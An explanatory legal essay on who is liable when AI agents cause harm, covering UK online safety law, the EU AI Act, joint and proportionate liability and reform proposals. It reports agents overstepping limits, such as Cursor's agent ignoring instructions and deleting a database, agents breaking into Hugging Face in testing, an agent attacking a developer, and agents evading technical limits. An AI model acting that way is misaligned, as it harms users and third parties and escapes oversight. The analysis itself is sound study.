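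Suppose a platform tests its AI moderator on 100,000 old posts and has staff check a sample of its decisions every day. One night the moderator restores a batch of deleted threats, and nobody can find out why. Although people have seen the threats, the platform's tests and daily checks give it a good defence to Ofcom. A platform that had used an AI moderator without testing or checking it would have a poor one, even if its moderator had made fewer mistakes.

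Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an autonomous system's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that companies must use technical limits to keep its decisions within the range they expect. They also warn that training may teach some agents to get around such limits. Like Ramakrishnan, they worry that companies that look closely for failures collect evidence against themselves. If several platforms use moderators built on similar models, they may all make the same mistake about which posts are protected as free speech.

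The same error can also fall under two standards. If an AI moderator reveals a user's home address while explaining why it removed her post, Ofcom would examine the platform's precautions. Under data protection law, the starting point would be the disclosure itself, though regulators soften such outcome duties in practice. A few online safety duties have also moved towards judging outcomes. Osborne Clarke notes that under the Crime and Policing Act, platforms must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. A platform whose AI rejected a valid report would probably be in breach, however carefully it had tested the software.

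It is not yet clear that duties of care change what people see. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Baroness Keeley, cited a recent Ofcom report which found that children were encountering about as much harmful content as before, nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. Poor compliance may be more to blame than the duties themselves. Reed and colleagues cite an Ofcom review of the first year's risk assessments, which found that many providers had left out important information and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

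### The accusation against the hotel

The hotel can probably get the post removed in the United Kingdom and the EU, but it is unlikely to recover much of its 5,000 euros under online safety law anywhere.

In England, the Online Safety Act does not require the platform to remove the post. Defamation has not been a crime there since 2010, so a post is not illegal content merely because it is defamatory. A rival who invented the accusation to take the hotel's customers might be committing fraud, but Mara was not dishonest and did not know the post existed. The agent provider has no duty under the Act either. Even if the provider ran a search service, the post was not one of its search results.

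In any case, the Act would not compensate the hotel. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that the Act requires services to have systems and processes for keeping users safe. Ofcom can use complaints to judge whether a service is doing enough, but it can't resolve individual complaints.

The hotel therefore has to rely on defamation law. It should complain to the platform, Mara and the agent provider at the same time. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website operator has a defence if it did not post the statement itself. It can lose that defence by mishandling a proper complaint, but only if the hotel can't identify the person who posted. This post appeared under Mara's name, so the platform will probably keep its defence if her name and account are enough to identify her.

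The hotel could have difficulty suing Mara. An English court can generally hear a defamation claim only against the author, editor or commercial publisher, unless suing one of them is not reasonably practicable. The statutory definition of an author excludes anyone who did not intend the statement to be published at all. Parliament did not write that exception for AI agents, but Mara fits it well, and the agent provider could try to use it too. If nobody qualifies as the author, the court can consider other defendants. Those most at risk of being sued would be people who learned of the post, could remove it and did nothing. Mara can easily delete it once the hotel writes to her, and the agent provider may be able to do so through its access to her account.

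If the hotel lost 4,000 euros before it discovered the post and another 1,000 while it waited for replies, a claim for failing to remove the post would cover only the 1,000. To recover the other 4,000, the hotel would have to persuade a court that Mara or the agent provider had published the accusation from the start, and show that its financial loss was serious.

The DSA gives the hotel a stronger way to have the post removed. It treats anything that breaks EU or national law as illegal content, including civil defamation. The hotel can send the platform a notice, which the platform must handle promptly and carefully. If the notice makes the illegality clear and the platform does nothing, the platform can lose its protection from liability. Recipients of a service can also seek compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach of its DSA duties, so a hotel with its own account on the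 review site could try to recover the 1,000 euros from the platform. The agent provider did not host the post, so the hotel's claim against it would again be for defamation.

In the United States, Section 230 allows the platform to ignore the hotel's complaint. The agent provider is the best defendant, since its product wrote the accusation and Section 230 probably does not protect it. The hotel would have to prove at least negligence, for example by showing that the provider let its agent publish allegations about named businesses without first asking the user to approve them.

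## Does the EU AI Act supply the missing duty-holder?

Online safety law largely doesn't cover the company behind Mara's agent because that company runs no platform and may not run a search engine. The EU AI Act avoids this problem because it regulates AI systems. If a company sells an AI system in the EU, the Act can impose duties on that company before anyone comes to harm, whichever services the system later acts on. But those duties are light unless the system counts as high-risk, and most personal agents probably don't.

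### Providers, deployers and model makers

Three of the Act's roles matter most for agents. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. An AI Act deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The provider of a general-purpose model supplies a model that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Mara's agent provider is the provider of the system, and the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. A company that has both roles has both sets of duties.

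Companies can also move between roles. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank job applicants would meet the last condition. It would then take on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, including risk management, technical documentation and a design that lets people oversee the system. A July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the original provider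 owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The agency would then be solely responsible for meeting these duties, perhaps with very little of the information it needs to do so.

It is harder to become the provider of a general-purpose model. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the European Commission's guidelines give that role to a company only if it retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it. A company that only gives a model instructions and connects it to tools does no retraining, so it does not meet this threshold.

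### Why most agents are not high-risk

The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition fits agents fairly well, but MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the first answer from the Commission's Henna Virkkunen prompted questions about whether agents always qualify. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states more clearly that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, although it calls the Commission's thinking on them "only preliminary".

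A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for certain uses in the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control.

Most uses listed in Annex III are decisions that institutions make about people. A personal agent usually works for the person the decision is about, for example by filling in a job application. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore classes recruitment agents as high-risk but lists only the Act's transparency rules for assistants that manage email and book travel, even though both can run on the same technology.

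The high-risk duties don't apply yet in any case. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Cooley notes that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

By then, more agents might count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. Having a person approve each decision would not avoid the classification either, according to the law firm Arthur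 Cox. A company that advertises an agent able to "run your whole office" might therefore have a high-risk system without intending to. The guidelines will not be binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission aimed to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The provider's easiest response would be to rule out hiring, lending and similar uses in everything it publishes. The same wording could also free it from any duty to help those who adapt the agent for those uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends also blocking these uses in the software, since a general statement may not convince a regulator if the agent's tools make the forbidden use easy.

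Some rules apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Since August 2026 it has also required providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, and it requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent's disclosure duties extend to people who receive its emails or read its posts. This is a generous reading of the duty to let people know they are dealing with AI, which concerns people who interact directly with the system. Even on that reading, a label on the post about the hotel would have shown that software wrote it, but not whose agent it was.

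### Mara is not an AI Act deployer

Mara was arranging her own trip and tidying her own accounts. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so under the Act her agent has a provider but no deployer.

This changes very little for an ordinary errand. Most of a deployer's duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs, apply only to high-risk systems. If Mara were a freelance translator flying for work, she would be a deployer under the AI Act but would still have almost no duties when her agent booked the flight.

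The exclusion matters more when a private person gives an agent a high-risk task. The Act requires a provider to make human oversight possible, either by building it into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. If the user is a private person, nobody has a legal duty to carry out those measures. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is too lenient even with professional deployers, who must monitor a high-risk system but aren't clearly required to carry out all of the provider's oversight measures. This worries them because deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions. For consumer agents, the sensible solution would be to require the provider to build the oversight in.

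The exclusion would probably also cover the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, if the "social experiment" was a hobby. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which is open-source, and the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. Even if Shambaugh had known the operator's name, the Act would have given him few grounds for a complaint.

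### What the Act assumes about AI systems

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that AI systems have clear boundaries when they go on the market, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can follow well-defined roles. They accept that these assumptions hold for much conventional AI but think they fail for agents.

Suppose that in 2028 Mara asks her agent to shortlist nannies from 80 applications. The agent's provider says in all its materials that the agent is not intended for hiring. The agent searches a public directory and engages a sub-agent it finds there, which another company sells as a tool for sorting any kind of list. The sub-agent puts applicants with foreign names at the bottom.

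It is hard to say where the AI system begins and ends. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems that together influence a decision as one system for the high-risk classification. This stops a company from splitting a risky system into harmless-looking parts. But the system that ranked the nannies existed for a few minutes, no company assembled it, and nobody put it on the market.

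Nobody could have tested every such combination in advance either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calculates that an agent taking *n* steps with *k* tools can follow up to *k*^*n* paths. With 20 tools and six steps, that is 64 million paths, and the number grows if the agent finds more tools in a directory.

The assumption of stable risks holds up better. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* considers it normal, planned behaviour for an agent to choose from a documented list of tools, but not to connect to tools outside that list. The provider of a high-risk agent could therefore restrict it to sub-agents that the provider had already tested. This would make the agent less useful but its risks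 much easier to assess, which is a reasonable trade-off in recruitment or medicine.

An agent can also change without finding new tools, for example as its memory of past errands gradually alters how it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such changes. That would in effect ban some agent designs.

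The Act's roles are the hardest part to apply. The provider of Mara's agent ruled out hiring, but the sub-agent's maker didn't rule out any uses. Under the draft guidelines, its list sorter could therefore be high-risk, even though the maker didn't know about Mara or the nannies. Mara gave her agent a purpose that its provider had forbidden. Article 25 covers "other third parties" as well as deployers, so a very literal reading could make her the provider of a high-risk AI system, responsible for writing its technical documentation. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but the Act doesn't offer an obviously better duty-holder.

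Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's worst gap is in how it covers the tools that agents use. The maker of a connector or database is usually not the provider of an AI system or a model. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about information and technical access. But a provider can't sign an agreement with the supplier of a tool that its software hasn't found yet. The provider must also monitor how its system interacts with other AI systems after launch, but it can't make their owners cooperate.

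Unlike a connector, a sub-agent is normally an AI system with its own provider. The Act can therefore identify a company responsible for each agent on an errand, but not one responsible for how the agents work together. If Mara's ticket was wrong because two agents read the same date differently, each provider could truthfully say that its own system had worked normally.

### The case that the Act already covers agents

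*AI Agents Under EU Law* gives a more optimistic account of the Act, at least in principle. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough that legislators don't need to amend it for each new design, and a provider's obligations depend largely on what its agent does. The paper advises providers to start by listing every action the agent can take, the data and services it can reach, and the people it can affect. This approach is close to impact-based thinking, even though the Act is technology-based.

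The provider's duties for high-risk agents are demanding and could prevent real accidents. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets the cybersecurity requirement to mean that an agent that summarises email should be able to read messages but technically unable to send or delete them. Telling the model not to delete anything is not a security control, because the model may ignore the instruction, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. But coding agents are not normally high-risk, so this duty would not have applied in that case.

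*AI Agents Under EU Law* concedes much of the critics' case on this point. The EU's general product safety rules probably don't cover software that isn't part of a physical product. Its Cyber Resilience Act deals with security against attacks and may not cover an agent that people use only through a website. No EU law therefore requires the provider of an agent like Mara's to show, before selling it, that it will not harm people in normal use. The AI Act's high-risk duties concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so they probably wouldn't cover a wasted 640-euro ticket.

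The stronger argument concerns general-purpose models, whose providers already have duties that apply whatever an agent built on the model is used for. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index relied on models from three companies. Providers must explain their models' capabilities and limitations to the companies that build on them, unless a model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is too vague about how much detail providers must give. Providers of models with "systemic risk", usually the most advanced models, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it belongs in this group.

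A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, the maker of Muse, refused to sign. It must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The safety part of the code requires companies to test a model with the tools and surrounding software that an agent would use, and to consider whether it might collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must restrict or withhold it.

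When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, they caused the kind of incident the code is meant to prevent. But Mara's accidents, such as the deleted photo archive, are too small to count as systemic risks, which must have a significant effect on the EU market or on society and be able to spread widely. The model developer also can't foresee every connector and permission that other companies will add. Gardhouse and colleagues add that safeguards in the model work better against a single harmful request than against a long series of steps that each look harmless.

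The code mentions measures that would help outsiders, such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents across companies' systems. But these are only options, so a company can decide that they are unsuitable for its model. The hotel would then still not know which agent in the chain had invented the accusation.

### Who enforces the Act

The Act doesn't give people harmed by AI a right to sue, so Mara and the hotel would need the civil claims described earlier to recover any money. They could complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU rules. If the same company made both the agent and its model, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise the agent instead. If a small firm had built the agent on another company's model, the national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model.

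This division makes it harder to investigate an accident that involves both. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced models must report serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a link is hard to establish when the model, the tools and the settings may all have contributed and different companies hold the records. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and enforcing the rules on agents was only part of their work.

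The hotel's complaint would probably not get that far. The hotel could object if the agent had failed to mark its text as AI-generated, but the Act doesn't require an ordinary personal agent to tell the truth about hotels.

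## Who pays when several parties contributed, or none can be found?

Mara's best claims are against her agent provider, because contract law and the EU's product liability rules largely make it responsible for the whole agent, whichever part failed. But that settles only who pays first. The provider will want some of the money back from its suppliers, a claimant in negligence has to show which company was careless, and a regulator needs to know whose conduct to change, so all of them have to find out what happened inside the chain.

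### Why the records may not explain the harm

Suppose the agent provider's log contains an instruction to a sub-agent to remove Mara's duplicate photographs, but the connector's log contains a command, sent with her credentials, to permanently delete her whole archive. Only the sub-agent's owner has a record of how the instruction became that command, and the owner has disappeared.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a broken attribution chain. Each organisation may keep good records of its own agents, but nobody can join the records without a shared way to identify the agents. Borrowed credentials make this harder, because the connector's log records Mara's name and not the agent that sent the command. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation cryptographically sign its part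 of the record. A signature commits the organisation to the entry but doesn't prove that the event happened.

The knowledge needed to interpret the logs is scattered too. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: the supplier kept the risk confidential, the supplier doesn't know about it either, or the risk comes from how different companies' technologies interact. The last is the hardest to prove. Only testing both agents together would have revealed the mix-up over Mara's travel date, and neither company could have run the other's agent in its own test environment.

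An agent's explanation after the event, such as the "confession" from Cursor's agent, is weak evidence. The reasoning a model writes while it works is more useful. It can also differ from what the model does, but Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools available, partly because a model can't solve some tasks without writing out certain steps.

Experts can rerun the errand, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce pointed out, but an agent may act differently each time, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose an expert runs Mara's errand 1,000 times and the archive disappears in 40 runs. The expert then gives the connector's delete command a clearer label, and the archive disappears in only 2 of another 1,000 runs. The court would then have good evidence that the label mattered. The expert couldn't run this test if the sub-agent was no longer available.

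A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Gabison and Xian (2025) suggest in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that American courts may do this when a system of agents is too complex or opaque to examine. But this inference traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, which is hard to show when several companies shared control.

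### Tracing responsibility through an agent's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method that courts could use to find the people behind an agent's actions. Software can't be legally at fault, so they look for evidence of human choices in three of its features:

- the goals its makers gave it, as evidence of intent;
- its ability to predict consequences, as evidence of what they could have foreseen;
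- its safeguards, as evidence of how much care they took.

The court then draws a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, with arrows showing who designed, instructed or created whom. It gives each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight, depending on how much that link contributed to the harm.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several sub-agents, called ScraperBots, that copy large amounts of protected material. Suppose the developer had put speed ahead of legal compliance, the system's own logs had shown warnings of infringement, and the only safeguard was a simple list of blocked websites. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot would then be heavy, and the arrow from the user would be light. If the user had told CreatorBot to get past a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow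 would be heavy too. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots represents no blame for either, but it links the copying to the developer's design.

This method would help Mara's lawyers decide which documents to request. They would want to know whether the provider had trained its agent to finish errands without interrupting users, and whether anyone had warned that it might delete the wrong files. They would need documents from two companies, because Mara's sub-agent came from a different company than the agent, whereas CreatorBot made its own sub-agents and most of the evidence was at one company. The method's weights also don't translate into percentages of blame. A heavy arrow and a moderate one could mean 50 and 30 percent, or 70 and 10.

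Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a developer can't claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training data. They leave the limits of this argument to the courts. Those limits would need to be strict, because a model trained on much of the public internet has probably processed a description of almost every risk. Their argument about warnings in a system's own logs is more convincing, since the company could have read those warnings.

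If nobody could have foreseen the behaviour and no weak safeguard allowed it, no one is at fault under the method. Mukherjee and Chang defend this as protection for responsible developers. The injured person would then bear the loss, unless a strict liability rule applied.

### Four rules for several possible wrongdoers

Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible. It generally applies when several parties' wrongs have caused a single harm that a court can't divide. Whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others. English law generally follows this rule, as does the EU's Product Liability Directive. Gabison and Xian expect American courts to apply it when they can't separate the effects of agents from different providers, partly because it avoids a dispute between expert witnesses.

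Proportionate liability makes each party pay only its own share. The court must be able to quantify every share, and the claimant bears the loss if one party is bankrupt or missing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some American states combine this rule with joint and several liability, which they apply only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 percent. Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act apportions fault between developers and deployers, though only in certain discrimination cases. Gabison and Xian's prediction therefore won't hold everywhere.

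Alternative liability applies when several people acted wrongfully but only one of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. The rule generally applies only if the claimant can't prove who caused the harm, sues everyone who might have, and shows that all of them acted wrongfully.

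Market-share liability goes further. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The same court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills. The rule requires an interchangeable product, and American courts have seldom applied it to anything except DES.

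Neither of these last two rules would help Mara much. She could use alternative liability if either her agent provider or the connector company had caused the deletion and both had been careless. She probably couldn't use it if the missing owner of the sub-agent might have caused the deletion, because she couldn't bring that person to court. Market-share liability fits even less well, because two agents that run on the same model can have different tools, instructions and permissions, so they are not interchangeable.

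### Dividing Mara's 1,200 euros

Suppose the evidence is good enough for a court to divide the blame for the archive's deletion. The court assigns 50 percent to the agent provider, which allowed permanent deletion without approval, and 30 percent to the connector company, which labelled its delete command badly. The other 20 percent goes to the sub-agent, which mistook different photographs for duplicates. Nobody can trace the sub-agent's owner, so Mara sues the provider and the connector company.

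| | Share of the loss | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | 600 euros | Pays Mara 1,200, recovers 360 from the connector company and ends up paying 840 | Pays 600 |
| Connector company | 360 euros | Pays 360 to the provider | Pays 360 |
| Sub-agent's owner | 240 euros | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| **Mara receives** | | **1,200 euros** | **960 euros** |

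The rules differ over who bears the untraceable party's 240-euro share. The provider bears it under joint and several liability, and Mara bears it under proportionate liability. Some courts would divide it between the two companies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, American law usually divides an uncollectible share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. The provider would then pay 150 of the 240 euros and the connector company 90, bringing their totals to 750 and 450 euros.

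In a state where joint and several liability starts at a threshold share of fault, a very small change in the court's findings could decide the outcome. The provider is exactly 50 percent at fault, so Mara can collect 1,200 euros from it if the threshold is 50 percent, but 960 if it is 51 percent. Probably no one could measure the provider's fault that precisely.

It may matter more whether the provider is responsible for the sub-agent. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and the employer 45 percent. The court added the two figures, which took the employer past the state's 60 percent threshold and made it liable for the entire loss. If a court likewise added the sub-agent's share to that of Mara's provider, the provider's share would be 70 percent, or 840 euros. Mara would then recover all 1,200 euros even under proportionate liability. A court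 might refuse because another company's sub-agent is not an employee, but the provider's software chose it.

There is also a case for making the suppliers pay. Gabison and Xian point out that if only the company running the main agent is liable, nobody has a reason to improve the sub-agents. Contribution claims partly solve this. The provider wouldn't sue the connector company over 360 euros, but it might if the same fault had affected 10,000 customers and the connector company's share was 3.6 million euros.

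### The share of the blame that people give to the AI

These calculations assume that a jury blames only people and companies. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four scenarios, one of which involved an AI system deleting data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

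About 36 percent of participants had blamed the AI in at least one scenario, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of those, the victim or the user received some of the AI's share the second time. Scaling up everyone else's share could account for this, except in 26 judgments where the victim or the user gained more than that.

One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Once the AI was no longer an option, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45, while the deployer's fell to 30. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would receive at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

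The participants neither discussed the case with each other nor heard lawyers argue it, so real juries may behave differently. If juries behave like the participants, Mara's claim over her archive is weak because she was both the user and the victim. In the few American states that still bar claims by anyone even slightly at fault, she could recover nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. This rule would not help when jurors shifted blame to the victim. It could also hurt Mara in the hotel's case, since a court that found her even slightly careless could make her pay the hotel's whole loss.

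### When the only known party is anonymous

None of these rules gets a victim compensated if the only person at fault can't be found. If a court held the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, entirely responsible, Shambaugh would be entitled to full compensation under either joint and several or proportionate liability, but he couldn't collect it without identifying the operator. A court could order GitHub to disclose what it knew about the account, but that might be only a disposable email address.

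Under joint and several liability, Shambaugh could recover all his damages from a model developer if he proved that it was even slightly at fault. But the operator had switched between several companies' models. To use alternative liability, Shambaugh would have to show that each company acted wrongfully, and supplying a model that somebody later misuses is not enough.

The same difficulty could arise with any agent that people run for themselves. Reid and colleagues explain that a commercial platform can give its agents identifiers, but no comparable issuer exists for self-hosted agents. An agent that has behaved badly can return under another name. British motor insurers fund a body that compensates people hurt by untraced drivers, but there is no such body for agents.

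### When thousands of agents each add a little

In the earlier example of the hotel whose rooms were all on hold, the hotel may recover nothing even if every agent and owner is known. Suppose 5,000 personal agents hold rooms over a summer while they compare prices, and the hotel loses 10,000 euros. Under proportionate liability, each owner would owe 2 euros, which is not worth claiming. Joint and several liability would let the hotel demand the full 10,000 euros from one owner, which would be absurd. Both rules also apply only to people who have done something wrong, and these owners used a free service as the booking site intended. If any one agent had not held a room, another would have held it.

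Looking at the agent providers makes more sense. If 3,000 of the 5,000 agents came from one provider, they caused about 6,000 euros of the loss, and without them the hotel would have had rooms to sell. A court could reasonably ask whether that provider should have limited how many rooms its agents held at once. This approach borrows from market-share liability, though here the hotel knows which provider's agents held the rooms. The hotel would still have to show that the provider was careless and overcome the usual bar on claims for pure economic loss.

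Preventing harm may be more realistic than compensating for it. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as energy retail, where one seller's small price cut makes many shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next seller. Reid and colleagues recommend delaying transactions before they take effect and pausing them automatically when too many agents act together. The company running the marketplace is better placed to add these safeguards than any agent's owner.

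### What regulators can do without tracing the fault

Outcome duties seem easier for regulators to enforce, because a regulator only has to show that a company failed to achieve the required result. European data protection law is the clearest example. A company that decides why and how to process personal data must follow the law's principles and be able to show that it has. Reed and colleagues argue that a company that lets an AI system make some of those choices remains responsible, because it chose to use the AI. Authorities in France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Greece took this approach to Clearview AI, which had automatically collected more than three billion facial images.

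The Dutch benefits case suggests that providers can be held responsible for agents that act autonomously. The tax authority blamed its software, as an agent provider might, but the data protection authority rejected that defence and, according to Reed and colleagues, a parliamentary inquiry confirmed the regulator's approach. Nobody had to establish which part of the system had singled out minorities before holding the tax authority responsible.

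But the case was easier than Mara's. The tax authority was a single, well-known organisation that had chosen the system, used it for its own purposes and recovered money from the people it flagged. Holding the deployer responsible works less well for a personal agent like Mara's, because she deployed it herself. Data protection law avoids holding her responsible by exempting purely personal activities, so a regulator would look to her agent provider instead. The Dutch ruling also wouldn't help anyone find an anonymous operator.

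A company's precautions still matter, because regulators enforce outcome duties almost as if they were duties of due diligence. Under its policy, for example, the British data protection regulator generally reserves its stronger powers for failures that are serious or become more frequent, and it gives credit to companies that report their own mistakes.

That approach suits ordinary software, which tends to repeat its mistakes. An agent might make 300 different mistakes for 300 customers, so a regulator that waits for a pattern could wait a long time. Reed and colleagues warn that investigating one mistake may reveal little about whether the agent will repeat it.

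Even a regulator that does act faces a further problem, because most of these duties fall on the business that uses the AI, while many of the risks come from its suppliers. Suppose a bank's agent starts revealing customers' balances after an update to the model. The bank is responsible, but it may not know what changed, and its regulator may have no power over the developer. Fining the bank gives it a reason to switch the agent off or find another supplier, but doesn't directly fix the problem at other banks using the same model.

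British financial regulation already has two partial answers. Firms that outsource important work must ensure that their suppliers disclose significant problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. This has led technology companies to offer special contracts to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents because the main risk is unpredictable. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system's stability or public confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its risks every year and test how it would cope with a disruption. Designation could eventually cover the largest model developers, but not the small company behind a connector or the untraceable owner of a sub-agent.

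## Which new rules could attach duties to agents without a single deployer?

Designating a few large suppliers would do little about the small firms and private individuals who are hardest to hold responsible for an agent. Most reform proposals try to solve this problem before any harm occurs. Some would set in advance who is responsible for an agent, or at least make that person easier to find. Others would rely on the shops, platforms and payment firms that agents have to use, or would compensate victims even if nobody finds the person at fault.

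### A named company for each agent

The United Kingdom already has a law of this kind for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. While the car drives itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat for how it drives, but that person must take over if the car gives enough warning.

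Interface describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for driving offences, but the Act relies mostly on regulatory penalties, such as fines and suspension of the car's authorisation. Injured people claim compensation under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The car's insurer pays them first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so they don't have to wait while companies dispute who was at fault.

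Interface would adapt this approach to agents by sorting them into five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user remains mostly liable. Developers and integrators start to take on responsibility at levels 3 and 4, and bear more of it at level 5, where the agent works with very little human intervention. As with the car, an agent could return responsibility to its user by giving enough warning. If Mara's agent had shown her the wrong date and waited for an answer, she would have become responsible for the mistake, but a 3 a.m. message that expired after ten seconds would not have been enough warning.

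Interface offers these levels mainly as a guide for courts and insurers. A law that followed the Automated Vehicles Act more closely would require a company to register as responsible for an agent before the agent could spend money, delete files or publish anything without asking. A regulator could fine the company or suspend the agent. In Mara's case, the obvious company to register would be her agent's provider. In the PocketOS case, it would have been Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and a motorist who had lost a booking could have looked up which company was responsible.

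The comparison with cars has limits. A car performs one task, and the Act can require it to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Reed and colleagues suggest a similar human standard for AI in general, but they accept that most human activities, which would include tidying someone's accounts, have no agreed measure of performance. An agent's autonomy can also change within one errand, for example if it asks before booking a flight but not before deleting photographs. Legislators could avoid many of these problems by regulating particular powers instead of whole agents. They could require a named company for any agent that can delete files permanently, and the company would have to have shown that the agent asks first. An agent that only searches would be exempt. The British scheme was not due to take full effect until the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of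 how well it works even for cars.

Authorisation could also be very hard on open-source projects. Volunteers who publish a free agent can't prove their financial standing or pay large fines, so they would have to stop or break the law. Legislators could exempt them and place the duty on any company that sells the software as a finished service, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive does. But the exemption would cover OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

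### Duties for every supplier

One company can't fix every fault, even if it accepts responsibility for them all. Reed and colleagues would therefore give duties to others in the supply chain according to each one's contribution to a risk, knowledge of it, control over it and ability to prevent it. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible.

The PocketOS deletion shows how this might work. Anthropic would have to tell its customers how often its model fails to follow rules against destructive actions. Anysphere would have to block those actions in Cursor's software, so that safety did not depend on the model following its instructions. Railway would have to delay deletions through every interface, as it now does, and PocketOS would have to keep powerful credentials out of the agent's reach. Any one of the last three measures would probably have saved the database.

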